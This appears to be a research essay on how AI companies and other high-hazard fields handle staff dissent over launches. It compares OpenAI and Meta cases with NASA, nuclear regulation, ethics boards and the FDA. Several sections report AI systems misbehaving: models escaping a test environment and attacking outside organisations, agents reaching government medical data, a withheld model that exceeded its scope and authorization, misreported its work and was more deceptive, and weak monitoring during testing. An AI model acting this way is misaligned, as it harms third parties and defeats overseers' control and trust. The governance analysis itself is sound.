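OpenAI's spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team, who also spoke anonymously, said the tests had taken a single week. This person thought a week was enough, although the schedule had been "squeezed". The company and its critics therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether a week was long enough. Outsiders can't judge that without seeing what the testers left out.

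That September, unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that a later analysis had found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, which the company then tracked as a severe risk. This conflicts with OpenAI's published assessment, which rated the model Medium for persuasion, within the limit for release. If the sources are right, the hurried tests gave the wrong result in at least one area, which would be a much stronger complaint than that people worked long hours.

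Fortune's sources described the same strain on research and safety teams over o1, which OpenAI released that autumn. This suggests that the pressure wasn't limited to one launch. The evidence still comes from anonymous sources, although OpenAI staff confirmed part of it.

### Adult content in ChatGPT

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. He described the change as treating adults like adults. Critics questioned whether OpenAI could keep the material away from children and worried that users might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

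Ryan Beiermeister led the team that wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products. According to the Wall Street Journal in February 2026, she had told colleagues that the company's defences against child-exploitation material were too weak and that it couldn't reliably keep adult content from teenagers. Members of an outside council on wellbeing, which OpenAI had set up in October 2025, also opposed the plan to allow adult content. The council could only advise, and OpenAI had said when announcing it that the company remained responsible for its own decisions. The plan fell outside the Safety Advisory Group's remit.

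OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in January 2026, saying she had discriminated against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company. The public evidence doesn't show which account is true. Either way, colleagues with similar objections saw a prominent critic of the plan lose her job.

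OpenAI missed its December date. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. The newspaper mentioned concerns among staff and investors, as well as OpenAI's wish to concentrate on its main products. The objectors got the outcome they wanted, though perhaps not because they had persuaded anyone.

Altman's announcement and the two statements about the dismissal are on the record. Accounts of the arguments inside the company and of the council's opposition come mainly from unnamed sources.

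### Companion chatbots at Meta

The evidence in the Meta case is the company's own messages, which New Mexico's attorney general obtained in a child safety lawsuit and Reuters reported on in January 2026. The messages are about what companion chatbots, AI characters that users talk to as friends or romantic partners, should be able to do when the user or the character is under 18.

In early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that he didn't think the company could defend a product that let adults create romantic characters who were minors. Meta's global head of safety agreed. Other staff wanted parents to be able to switch the chatbots off. The messages that Reuters described don't mention a review body. They show these employees arguing with the product team directly, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, settling the matter.

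According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. In March, one employee told another that they had pushed hard for parental controls and that the product's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

Meta replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents. Its spokesman argued that even this selection showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic characters. The spokesman has a point, because Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with his safety staff on the question that the head of child safety policy raised. He seems to have overruled them on parental controls. Reports that treat all of this as one decision oversimplify the case.

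Meta had a review process for chatbot behaviour, and it failed even though nobody bypassed the reviewers. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal rulebook that permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist had approved it. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and removed them.

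In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls, about two years after its staff had asked for such controls.

Internal messages are good evidence of what employees thought at the time, before they had any reason to justify themselves in public. But one side in a lawsuit chose which messages to present, and the one about parental controls is an employee's second-hand report of what Zuckerberg had decided.

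### The warnings about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Around the end of September, the New York Times reported that two employees had warned top executives months earlier.

The employees wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. According to messages the Times saw, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. By the Times's own account, executives considered the request and turned it down, although the article's opening says they ignored the two employees. Turning the request down is arguably worse for the company than ignoring it, because it means that at least some executives knew about the concern and put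 the schedule first.

The warnings went straight to executives, and the article mentions no review body. Staff told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security and that Altman was not closely involved. The article doesn't name the executives who wrote the replies, so it's unclear whether Brockman or Stuckey was among them.

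OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He added that it had slowed some development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised "a need to move faster". In the remarks the Times printed, he did not dispute the emails.

This account also complicates the explanation from Pachocki, the chief scientist, that the company had underestimated the model that escaped. He may have underestimated it himself, but at least two employees had seen a problem with the monitoring. Part of OpenAI's difficulty, then, was that the people who saw the danger couldn't get anyone with authority to act on it, and better forecasts wouldn't fix that.

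The Times found a similar pattern with outsiders who reported security flaws. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, told OpenAI about a bug that would have exposed users' private chats. Their report made no progress in the official programme until one of them contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all responded promptly. Hacktron, a security firm, showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey called its methods "pretty sad" in a shared chat channel, but he later apologised and the company paid a reward. These cases suggest that OpenAI's formal channels worked poorly and that personal contacts worked better, though neither case was about a launch. An employee without friends in senior positions would have the same problem as an outsider.

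The emails are the best evidence because their writers couldn't have known what would happen in July. The employees' statements that there was no response are weaker evidence, since they spoke anonymously and outsiders can't check what they said. The Times discloses in its article that it has sued OpenAI over copyright. The account doesn't show that the monitoring the employees wanted would have stopped the attack. It also doesn't include how many other warnings executives received that spring that were not followed by any harm, so it is hard to tell how much this one should have stood out.

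### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In a statement to journalists, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the new model was less prone to "laziness", by which she meant giving up when a task became difficult. But "it didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it reported its work to users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessors.

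Jain described a trade-off between the two faults. A model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but it is also more likely to find a way around a deliberate restriction. No one has reported that the product team objected in this case. Product and safety teams could easily weigh the usefulness and the risk differently, but everyone may have looked at the same test results and agreed.

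No published source appears to name who made the decision. ITPro and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both attribute it to OpenAI as a whole. The Times says the company acted because of concerns its researchers had raised, but not who agreed with them. Jain gave the public explanation, but a head of safety systems might well do that even if the chief executive had made the decision. The published framework gives the chief executive the last word. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model back, or whether Jain's own team could stop the release without it.

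Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published by the AI news site Transformer, gives OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but thinks that a private company should not be the one to decide. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and it apparently took weeks to tell officials after its agents got into Australian government medical data. Jackson also argues that even a developer with a perfect record would have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and a competitor that is behind may see the delay as an opportunity. He wants a regulatory framework under which governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

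He considers whether OpenAI withdrew the model to impress investors and the public with its power. He doubts it, because many people who work on AI sincerely believe in its dangers and because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. He also points out that the model already on sale was not free of the same faults. On the day the decision became public, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

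Jackson's general argument is stronger against decisions to release a model than against this one. If a regulator had to approve each release, OpenAI could still have kept GPT-6.1 Astra back by not applying. The regulator would make a difference when the company wanted to release a model. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on OpenAI doing the same next time, rather than a reason to regret what it did in September.

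OpenAI said it would use the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It did not tell ITPro whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, where most of the incidents with its agents had happened.

OpenAI announced the decision, and nobody disputes that it was made. The company's own explanation is the only evidence of its reasons, and there is almost no evidence of how it reached the decision.

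### Sorting the cases

The table treats the three allegations about the Deployment Safety Board separately, because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Dispute | What happened | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 enhancements, 2022 | Altman reported three approvals where the safety board had given one. Bypassed, if OpenAI used the other two. | Two press investigations |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Body bypassed | Sworn testimony and Microsoft's confirmation |
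| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | An alleged attempt to bypass the body | Sworn testimony |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff tested in a hurry. The review body's part is unknown. | Unnamed sources, partly confirmed by the company |
| Adult content, 2025–2026 | Management first went ahead against its outside advisers' objections. The safety view prevailed later, perhaps for other reasons. | Unnamed sources and public statements |
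| Meta's chatbots, 2024 | No body involved, as far as the messages show. The chief executive overruled staff on parental controls. | Internal messages in a lawsuit |
| Monitoring, 2026 | No body involved, as far as is known. Executives turned the warnings down. | Messages seen by a newspaper |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Safety view prevailed. The deciding body is unknown. | Company statement |

None of these disputes clearly involved a chief executive overriding an internal review body's advice against a launch. The closest case is the adult content plan, where the body consisted of outside advisers. The published frameworks provide most carefully for overrides, but in the public cases the problem usually arose earlier, when nobody consulted the review body or when the staff who objected had no such body to go to.

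This may reflect how developers behave, or it may have more to do with which disputes become public. If a safety team asks for three weeks and gets them, nobody resigns, leaks an email or sues, so newspapers have nothing to report. Disputes that end in compromise are probably the most common and the least visible.

Publicly known disputes can give a misleading picture of how often executives overrule safety staff. Suppose a developer has 100 launch disputes. Executives overrule safety staff in 10 of them, and the other 90 end in a way the safety staff can accept. If someone goes public about 4 of the 10 but only 1 of the 90, outsiders know of five disputes, and executives overruled safety staff in four of them. Outsiders might reasonably conclude that this happens 80 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

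The effect can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra either because it had reason to be proud of the decision or because customers were expecting the model and it had to tell them something. Executives seldom announce that they have overridden their advisers, and an override may leave no trace if the reviewers stay in their jobs and say nothing. The lack of publicly known overrides could mean that overrides are rare, or that the staff who know about them have a lot to lose by talking.

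Lawsuits and accidents also affect which disputes become public. Murati testified about the safety board because Musk had sued, and Meta's messages came out because New Mexico had sued. The two employees' emails about monitoring became news because of what OpenAI's models did in July. Without those events, the Times would probably not have written about the emails, and the executives' reply would look like an ordinary decision about priorities.

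The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. OpenAI accounts for five of the six disputes, but it has also had a chief executive's dismissal, a public trial and years of close press attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who criticises its safety record, told the Times that poor security was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", but added that other AI companies were not much better. Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear in the table, possibly because they handle disagreements well or because nobody has yet forced them to disclose their emails.

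## How do other high-hazard fields settle technical dissent?

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive the final decision on a launch. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had left the company and argued that AI laboratories should adopt practices from nuclear power and aviation. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

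Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thinks no longer works now that models are so capable. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him on the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" at nuclear plants and busy airports, which keep one person's mistake from leading to disaster. He added that AI companies don't know how to work like this, "but other people do". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) includes a reply from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the company was working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

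Robinson saw a dozen launches from the inside, so his account of the pace deserves weight. His remedy is harder to apply to AI than it sounds. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000. Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps and valves because thousands of them have run for decades. Nobody has a similar record for a new model, and a model that gets past one safeguard may get past the next in the same way.

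He also said that he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the speed of events made this nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Redundant safeguards wouldn't solve that problem. Other hazardous fields have formal procedures, which vary considerably, for staff who think a decision is dangerous.

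| Procedure | Who decides | What happens while the dispute is open |
|---|---|---|
| NASA formal dissent | Managers at successive levels, after a technical authority has tried to mediate | The project can usually continue at its own risk. |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission differing professional opinion | A senior manager, after an advisory panel has reported | The disputed position stays in force. |
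| Research ethics board | The board, which holds a veto | The study cannot start. |
| Food and Drug Administration drug review | A senior official, after advice from staff reviewers | The drug stays off the market. |
| Hospital ethics consultation | The doctor and the patient or family, with the consultant's help | The current treatment normally continues. |
| Texas hospital committee | The committee | Treatment continues, but the hospital may end it after a fixed period. |

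### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing soon after launch. Engineers suspected damage and asked three times for pictures of the wing from military cameras, but never got them. The head of the mission management team asked colleagues whether anyone officially needed the pictures, but she didn't ask the engineers who wanted them.

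The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, whereas NASA normally required proof that it was safe. They couldn't do this without images of the damage, and had to rely on a damage model calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. The product team in the invented biology dispute makes the same demand when it insists that testing must "show" danger before the safeguards apply.

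The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to set up an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and all waivers from them. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard centre). NASA (2013) also traces its formal protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report.

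NASA first copied a Navy submarine safety programme and gave named engineers independent "warrants" over technical matters. It later moved to an arrangement closer to the one Goddard already had, with separate chains of command for project managers, engineers and safety staff. The engineers and safety staff who act as technical authorities still get their funding from outside the project. Under NASA's (2020) governance handbook, they decide whether to exempt a project from one of their technical requirements. The project manager remains responsible for the project's safety and success.

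Under the same handbook, an employee who disagrees with a decision can still agree to support it fully, or can raise a formal dissent. A formal dissent has four main steps:

1. The dissenter asks for NASA to record and resolve the disagreement through the formal process.
2. The two sides write down together which facts they agree on, and then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They jointly present both views to the next level of management.
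4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the process or the result can appeal upwards, level by level, as far as the NASA Administrator.

A manager who rejects the dissent must explain why to both the dissenter and the managers above. The second step takes little effort and would help considerably in the hypothetical dispute, where the two sides haven't noticed that they are arguing about five separate issues.

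NASA doesn't want staff to use its dissent procedure for ordinary differences of taste. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of training slides, lists "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" among the remarks that don't qualify. Before anyone files a dissent, the technical authority is supposed to look for people who disagree, explain the dissenters' reasoning to the project manager and mediate. On a single project, the same authority may mediate, guide the dissent through the process and rule on waivers.

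The formal dissent process is also meant to end arguments. Hyde and his co-presenters describe a problem they call "churn", which includes threatening to file a dissent to delay a decision. They say the most common form is a disagreement that continues after a decision because nobody has filed a dissent and forced a resolution.

NASA's procedural requirements for space flight projects, NPR 7120.5, state that managers and technical authorities should, where possible, resolve a disagreement before acting on it. In the meantime, the manager may proceed "at risk" after informing the next level up. If an AI developer copied this rule alone, the product lead could launch before a dispute with safety staff was settled. But if a decision puts people in danger, NASA also requires the technical authority to agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it, such as astronauts, or their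 representative to consent.

In June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight since the Columbia accident, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, declared themselves "no-go" because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. He argued that NASA might lose the shuttle to foam damage but not the crew, who could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that reasoning enough not to take the matter further, and Discovery flew safely in July.

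One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since a flight with a one in 50 risk of disaster would still end safely 98 per cent of the time. But the two objections reached the decision-maker on the record before the launch, which hadn't happened with Columbia.

NASA is probably the closest of these cases to an AI developer, because the same organisation builds the vehicle, sets the launch date and hears objections. But its Administrator answers to the president and Congress and has no investors expecting revenue. Griffin also had a fallback that he could describe and check. His astronauts had agreed to fly, whereas the strangers a released model might harm have not agreed to the risk.

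### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects civilian reactors, and its staff often disagree about what to allow. An employee who objects to a draft can file a "non-concurrence" while it circulates for agreement. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion".

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the current procedure. A programme manager screens the submission and can first try "rapid resolution", usually a meeting between the dissenter and the manager who will decide. If they agree and the dissenter withdraws the submission, the case closes. The agency aims to finish this mediation in ten business days.

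If it fails, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people. The dissenter can suggest names, and one of the three should come from that list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, normally from another office. No member should have authority over the dissenter, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the dissenter agree on a written summary of the issues, so that the panel addresses the right question. It then investigates and reports, with a goal of 75 business days.

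The panel's report is only advice. A senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, makes the decision and must give reasons. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Contractors can't appeal. The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle any appeal within another 77, so a case that is appealed should take about ten months in total.

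In one case, an engineer filed a dissent on 6 October 2008 about how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was closing the long-running safety question of whether debris from a broken pipe could clog the pumps that cool a reactor. Eric Leeds, the director of the office that regulates reactors, appointed three colleagues to review it on 4 November (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). They reported the following March, and Leeds gave his decision on 27 May, almost eight months after the filing. The engineer had appealed by 9 July, according to the commission's list of records.

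The disputed position stays in force during the review, since the procedure covers only settled positions. Managers are supposed to act sooner if the dissent concerns an immediate danger to the public. Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that its reactors should stop operating until the owner had shown they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014, and the plant kept running in the meantime.

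*NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, describes staff who opposed the agency's approval of a plant owner's requests in 2017. The group objects that the dissenter's nominee is always in a minority on the panel. The objection is fair, but a panel made up mostly of the dissenter's nominees would be sympathetic rather than neutral. It seems more important that the panel's conclusions aren't binding, and that the manager who decides may run the office whose position is in dispute.

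Staff don't use these routes often. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission chart of non-concurrences per year from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25, though the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually. Low numbers could mean that informal discussion works or that staff are afraid to file. In an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) sensibly declines to treat a rise or fall in filings as a measure of success.

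There is less evidence on whether dissent changes decisions. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the dissent channels of several US agencies in *Stifling Dissent* and found few public cases in which dissent led to a change or even a serious reconsideration. Senior managers told Harrison that they would keep the procedures even if no dissent ever altered a decision, because they value giving staff a formal answer. That is a respectable reason to hear people, but it wouldn't satisfy an engineer who thinks a reactor is unsafe.

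Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two procedures, and the nuclear agency's own tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness. He also compared the procedures with those at NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer. Three of the four had an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps people raise and resolve complaints, and he recommended one for the nuclear agency. But the three government bodies measured performance only through staff surveys. The case for recommending these procedures to AI developers therefore rests mainly on their design, because the agencies haven't measured whether they lead to better decisions.

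Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report more retaliation than its rules would suggest. In a survey of staff who had filed formal objections, three quarters of respondents reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt that colleagues had excluded them from work, and a quarter reported verbal abuse, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These are the respondents' own accounts, and people who felt badly treated may have been more likely to answer, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews.

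Fear also affects people who never file. Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 per cent of staff would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. Some of the rest may prefer to talk to their manager, but 13 per cent of staff said in 2015 that fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law.

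The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own study of the problem, released in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceived reprisal may stop staff from speaking, but that the data didn't conclusively show reprisal to be pervasive. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, disagreed in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), noting that the study's author had managed the dissent programmes for many years. The two readings are closer than his title implies, because the study also argues that perceived retaliation matters as much as real retaliation. Staff who believe that dissent ruined a colleague's career will keep quiet whether or not it did.

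A panel that reviewed the programme 16 years earlier had already urged the agency to reduce fear of retaliation (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Report on the Differing Professional Views/Opinions Program at the NRC*, 2002). The agency adopted the appeal that the panel also proposed, but an agency evidently can't remove fear by changing its rules.

The nuclear agency differs from an AI company mainly because it is the outside regulator. It owns no reactors, and its managers don't lose a product launch if they accept a dissent. Its staff can also take safety concerns to the inspector general or Congress. An AI developer that adopted the same kind of panel would still have to decide its own case, and might have replaced the disputed model before the ten months were over.

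### Research ethics boards

At American universities and hospitals that do federally funded research, nobody can override a research ethics board to let a study begin. Under the federal rule 45 CFR 46.112, officials of the institution may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't.

Under this rule, the board and the officials can each block a study. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The study waits until the board approves it, so the researcher can't get it through by letting time run out. If an AI developer adopted the same rule, its chief executive could hold back a model that the review body had cleared, but could not release one that it had stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, by contrast, can launch a model against the Safety Advisory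 Group's advice.

A review board with the power to veto research can still judge it badly. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study that a board at Johns Hopkins University had approved. The federal office that oversees these boards then suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people, an effect no internal rule could have had.

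Researchers can also sometimes choose their board. In 2009 Congress's Government Accountability Office invented a surgical gel and a company to sell it, then submitted a fake study to three commercial boards. Two refused it, but the third approved it unanimously. A developer that let its product team choose among several internal councils would have the same weakness.

Overly strict oversight can also do harm. Hospitals in Michigan had sharply reduced bloodstream infections in intensive care by using a short checklist. In 2007 the same federal office objected that the project hadn't gone through proper ethics review, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the office changed its position early the next year. The checklist posed almost no danger to patients, so the delay protected hardly anyone.

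The comparison with AI developers is weakest on enforcement. Ethics boards have power because a government rule requires their approval and an institution can lose federal funds if it ignores them. The boards also review a written plan for a study with a limited number of participants and risks that medical researchers often know how to measure. An AI review body may have to judge a product that millions of people will use for purposes its developer didn't plan.

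### The approval of eteplirsen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug, and it can overrule its own scientists who review the evidence. In 2016 it did so in an unusually public dispute over eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The disease is fatal and mainly affects boys. Patients' muscles produce almost none of the protein dystrophin.

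The maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, sought accelerated approval, which required it to show that the drug changed some measurement "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. After 48 weeks of treatment, average dystrophin in 12 patients had risen from 0.16 per cent of the normal level to 0.44 per cent.

The FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not meet the standard for accelerated approval. The review team also recommended refusal. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve the drug anyway. She reasoned that even small amounts of dystrophin might help, and she gave weight to the seriousness of the disease and the patients' lack of options.

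Ellis Unger, a senior official on the reviewers' side, appealed in July. His case went to an internal board that mainly examines whether the agency followed its procedures and gave the dissenter a fair hearing. Its chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, shared his doubts about the evidence and warned that approval could encourage other companies to apply before doing adequate research. The board could only advise the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. He deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved the drug on 19 September 2016.

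By this stage the two sides mostly agreed about the dystrophin measurements. They disagreed about what "reasonably likely" meant and how much uncertainty dying children should have to accept, so another expert panel probably couldn't have settled the matter. Woodcock made the kind of judgement that the law expects of an official, but her decision also bound the FDA to a low standard of evidence that later companies could cite. The agency required Sarepta to run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the company missed the original deadline.

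Woodcock's early involvement is harder to defend. Borio's report criticised her for making her view known before the reviewers had finished their work. According to Unger, whom the report quotes, Woodcock also said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning that without approval it might run out of money to study its drugs. If a regulator with no stake in a company can consider its finances relevant, an executive who owns shares in an AI developer is likely to give them more weight.

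The FDA's reviewers only advise, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does, but a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it. The commissioner and the head of the drug centre don't work for the company selling the drug, whereas the chief executive of an AI developer in effect both submits the application and approves it. The FDA also has decades of experience with clinical trials and a legal standard for evidence, yet its officials still disagreed over one number. Better measurements would reduce disputes about AI models without eliminating them.

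### Hospital ethics consultation

Doctors and families sometimes disagree about whether to continue life support for a patient who is unlikely to recover. Many American hospitals offer an ethics consultation, in which one or more trained consultants talk to everyone involved, explain the options and look for a decision they can all accept. The consultants may recommend a decision but normally can't impose one. If the talks fail, the current treatment usually continues, so a family that wants life support can keep it by not agreeing to stop.

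Researchers have tested this form of mediation, but none of the procedures above, in randomised trials. In the largest trial, *Effect of Ethics Consultations on Nonbeneficial Life-Sustaining Treatments in the Intensive Care Setting*, Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) enrolled 551 intensive-care patients at seven American hospitals. Staff had identified a conflict over values in each patient's treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to receive usual care.

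Death rates in the two groups didn't differ significantly. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there, 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer on a ventilator. Of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives who gave their views, 87 per cent found the consultations helpful.

The authors took this to mean that consultation reduces treatment that only prolongs dying. That is plausible, but the main benefit appears only among the patients who died, and nobody could identify them when the trial started. Comparing only those patients can mislead if the consultations affected who survived, though the similar death rates make this less of a concern. The trial also measured how long treatment lasted, and resolving a dispute sooner doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

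Later trials have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation based on the goals of health care ethics consultation*, randomised 62 patients in Taiwan and found shorter stays and more agreement about the goals of care. The trial was small, so it adds only modest support.

Andereck and colleagues (2014), in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, found no significant benefit from involving ethicists in patients' cases. They enrolled 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days, and ethicists joined every case in the intervention group, whether or not anyone disagreed. Schneiderman's team had enrolled only patients whose cases involved a known conflict. The simplest explanation for the different results is that ethicists are of little use without a dispute to mediate, although the Andereck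 trial may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Curtis and colleagues tested something similar in *Randomized Trial of Communication Facilitators to Reduce Family Distress and Intensity of End-of-Life Care* (2016). Their facilitators, who weren't ethics consultants, helped families and hospital staff understand each other, partly by using mediation techniques. Among patients who died, the average stay in intensive care was much shorter with a facilitator. Relatives had fewer symptoms of depression after six months, though not after three.

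The trials give some support to mediation for real conflicts about values. None of them compared a mediator with a body that could decide. Each case also involved only one patient, with the family in the room to speak for the person at risk. A conversation might help an AI developer's staff agree on how much residual risk to accept, but it can't establish whether the filter works.

Texas gives a hospital committee much more power. Under a 1999 state law, a doctor who thinks life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate can refuse to continue it, and the hospital's ethics or medical committee then reviews the refusal. The doctor can't sit on the committee for that case. The family gets advance notice, may attend and receives the decision in writing. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital must try to find another provider and keep treating the patient for 25 days. After that, the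 doctor may withdraw treatment and is protected from lawsuits. The waiting period was ten days until legislators extended it in 2023.

Under Texas law, delay favours the hospital once a committee has ruled, whereas in an ordinary consultation it favours the family. Facilitation still happens in Texas, but it may well be different when everyone knows that one side can ask for a ruling.

In October 2019 a committee at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth agreed with doctors who wanted to end life support for a baby, Tinslee Lewis. The doctors believed that the treatment was causing her pain and that she wouldn't recover. Her mother sued, and court orders kept the treatment going. Tinslee left the hospital in April 2022, still seriously ill and in need of a ventilator. One case can't show how often such committees are wrong. Her mother could contest a "final" decision because she knew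 about it, had a lawyer and could ask a judge to stop the hospital. People who might be harmed by an AI model's release usually don't know that a review body has met.

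## Should the body mediate or decide who is right?

The review body in the hypothetical biology dispute has five days to act, but the company has never settled whether the body should broker an agreement, advise the chief executive or give a ruling. How much this matters depends on the downsides of each outcome.

Suppose that a three-week delay costs $90 million in lost sales, or $30 million a week, and that the extra work removes the danger completely. A serious failure after a full release would cost $10 billion. Safety staff put the chance of one at 2 per cent, and the product team puts it at 0.1 per cent. Waiting pays for itself if the chance is above 0.9 per cent, since 0.9 per cent of $10 billion is $90 million. The safety staff's estimate is above that threshold and the product team's is below it, so each team is right given its own estimate.

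The company could also release the model on Tuesday with biology answers switched off and add them three weeks later. This would cost $10 million a week, because some customers want those answers, but it would cap the loss from a failure at $500 million. The expected cost is $40 million by the safety staff's estimate ($30 million plus 2 per cent of $500 million) and $30.5 million by the product team's.

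| Choice | Expected cost, safety staff's view ($m) | Expected cost, product team's view ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Full launch on Tuesday | 200 | 10 |
| Wait three weeks | 90 | 90 |
| Limited release for three weeks | 40 | 30.5 |

If the launch has to wait until the teams agree, both prefer the limited release to waiting, and a mediator may only need to point this out. But if the launch goes ahead by default, the product team has no reason to agree to the limited release, because it expects that option to cost $20.5 million more than a full launch. Safety staff think the limited release would save the company $160 million, but they have no budget to pay the product team to accept it. At most, they can offer something like engineers to help with the next launch.

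These figures rest on some generous assumptions. A larger test might well leave the question open, so waiting probably wouldn't remove the risk. If waiting only halved the chance of failure, it would cost $190 million by the safety staff's estimate, barely better than launching. The table also uses the same chance of failure for three limited weeks as for a full release, which probably makes the limited release look too expensive. It treats a 2 per cent chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million, although the larger loss might bankrupt the company. Finally, the calculation assumes that each team's estimate is honest, although both teams have a reason to exaggerate.

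The table's figures also depend on the company paying for all the harm. If it paid only a tenth and people outside the company bore the rest, a full launch would cost it $20 million even at the safety staff's 2 per cent, less than either alternative. An executive who counted only the company's losses could accept everything the safety staff said about the danger and still launch.

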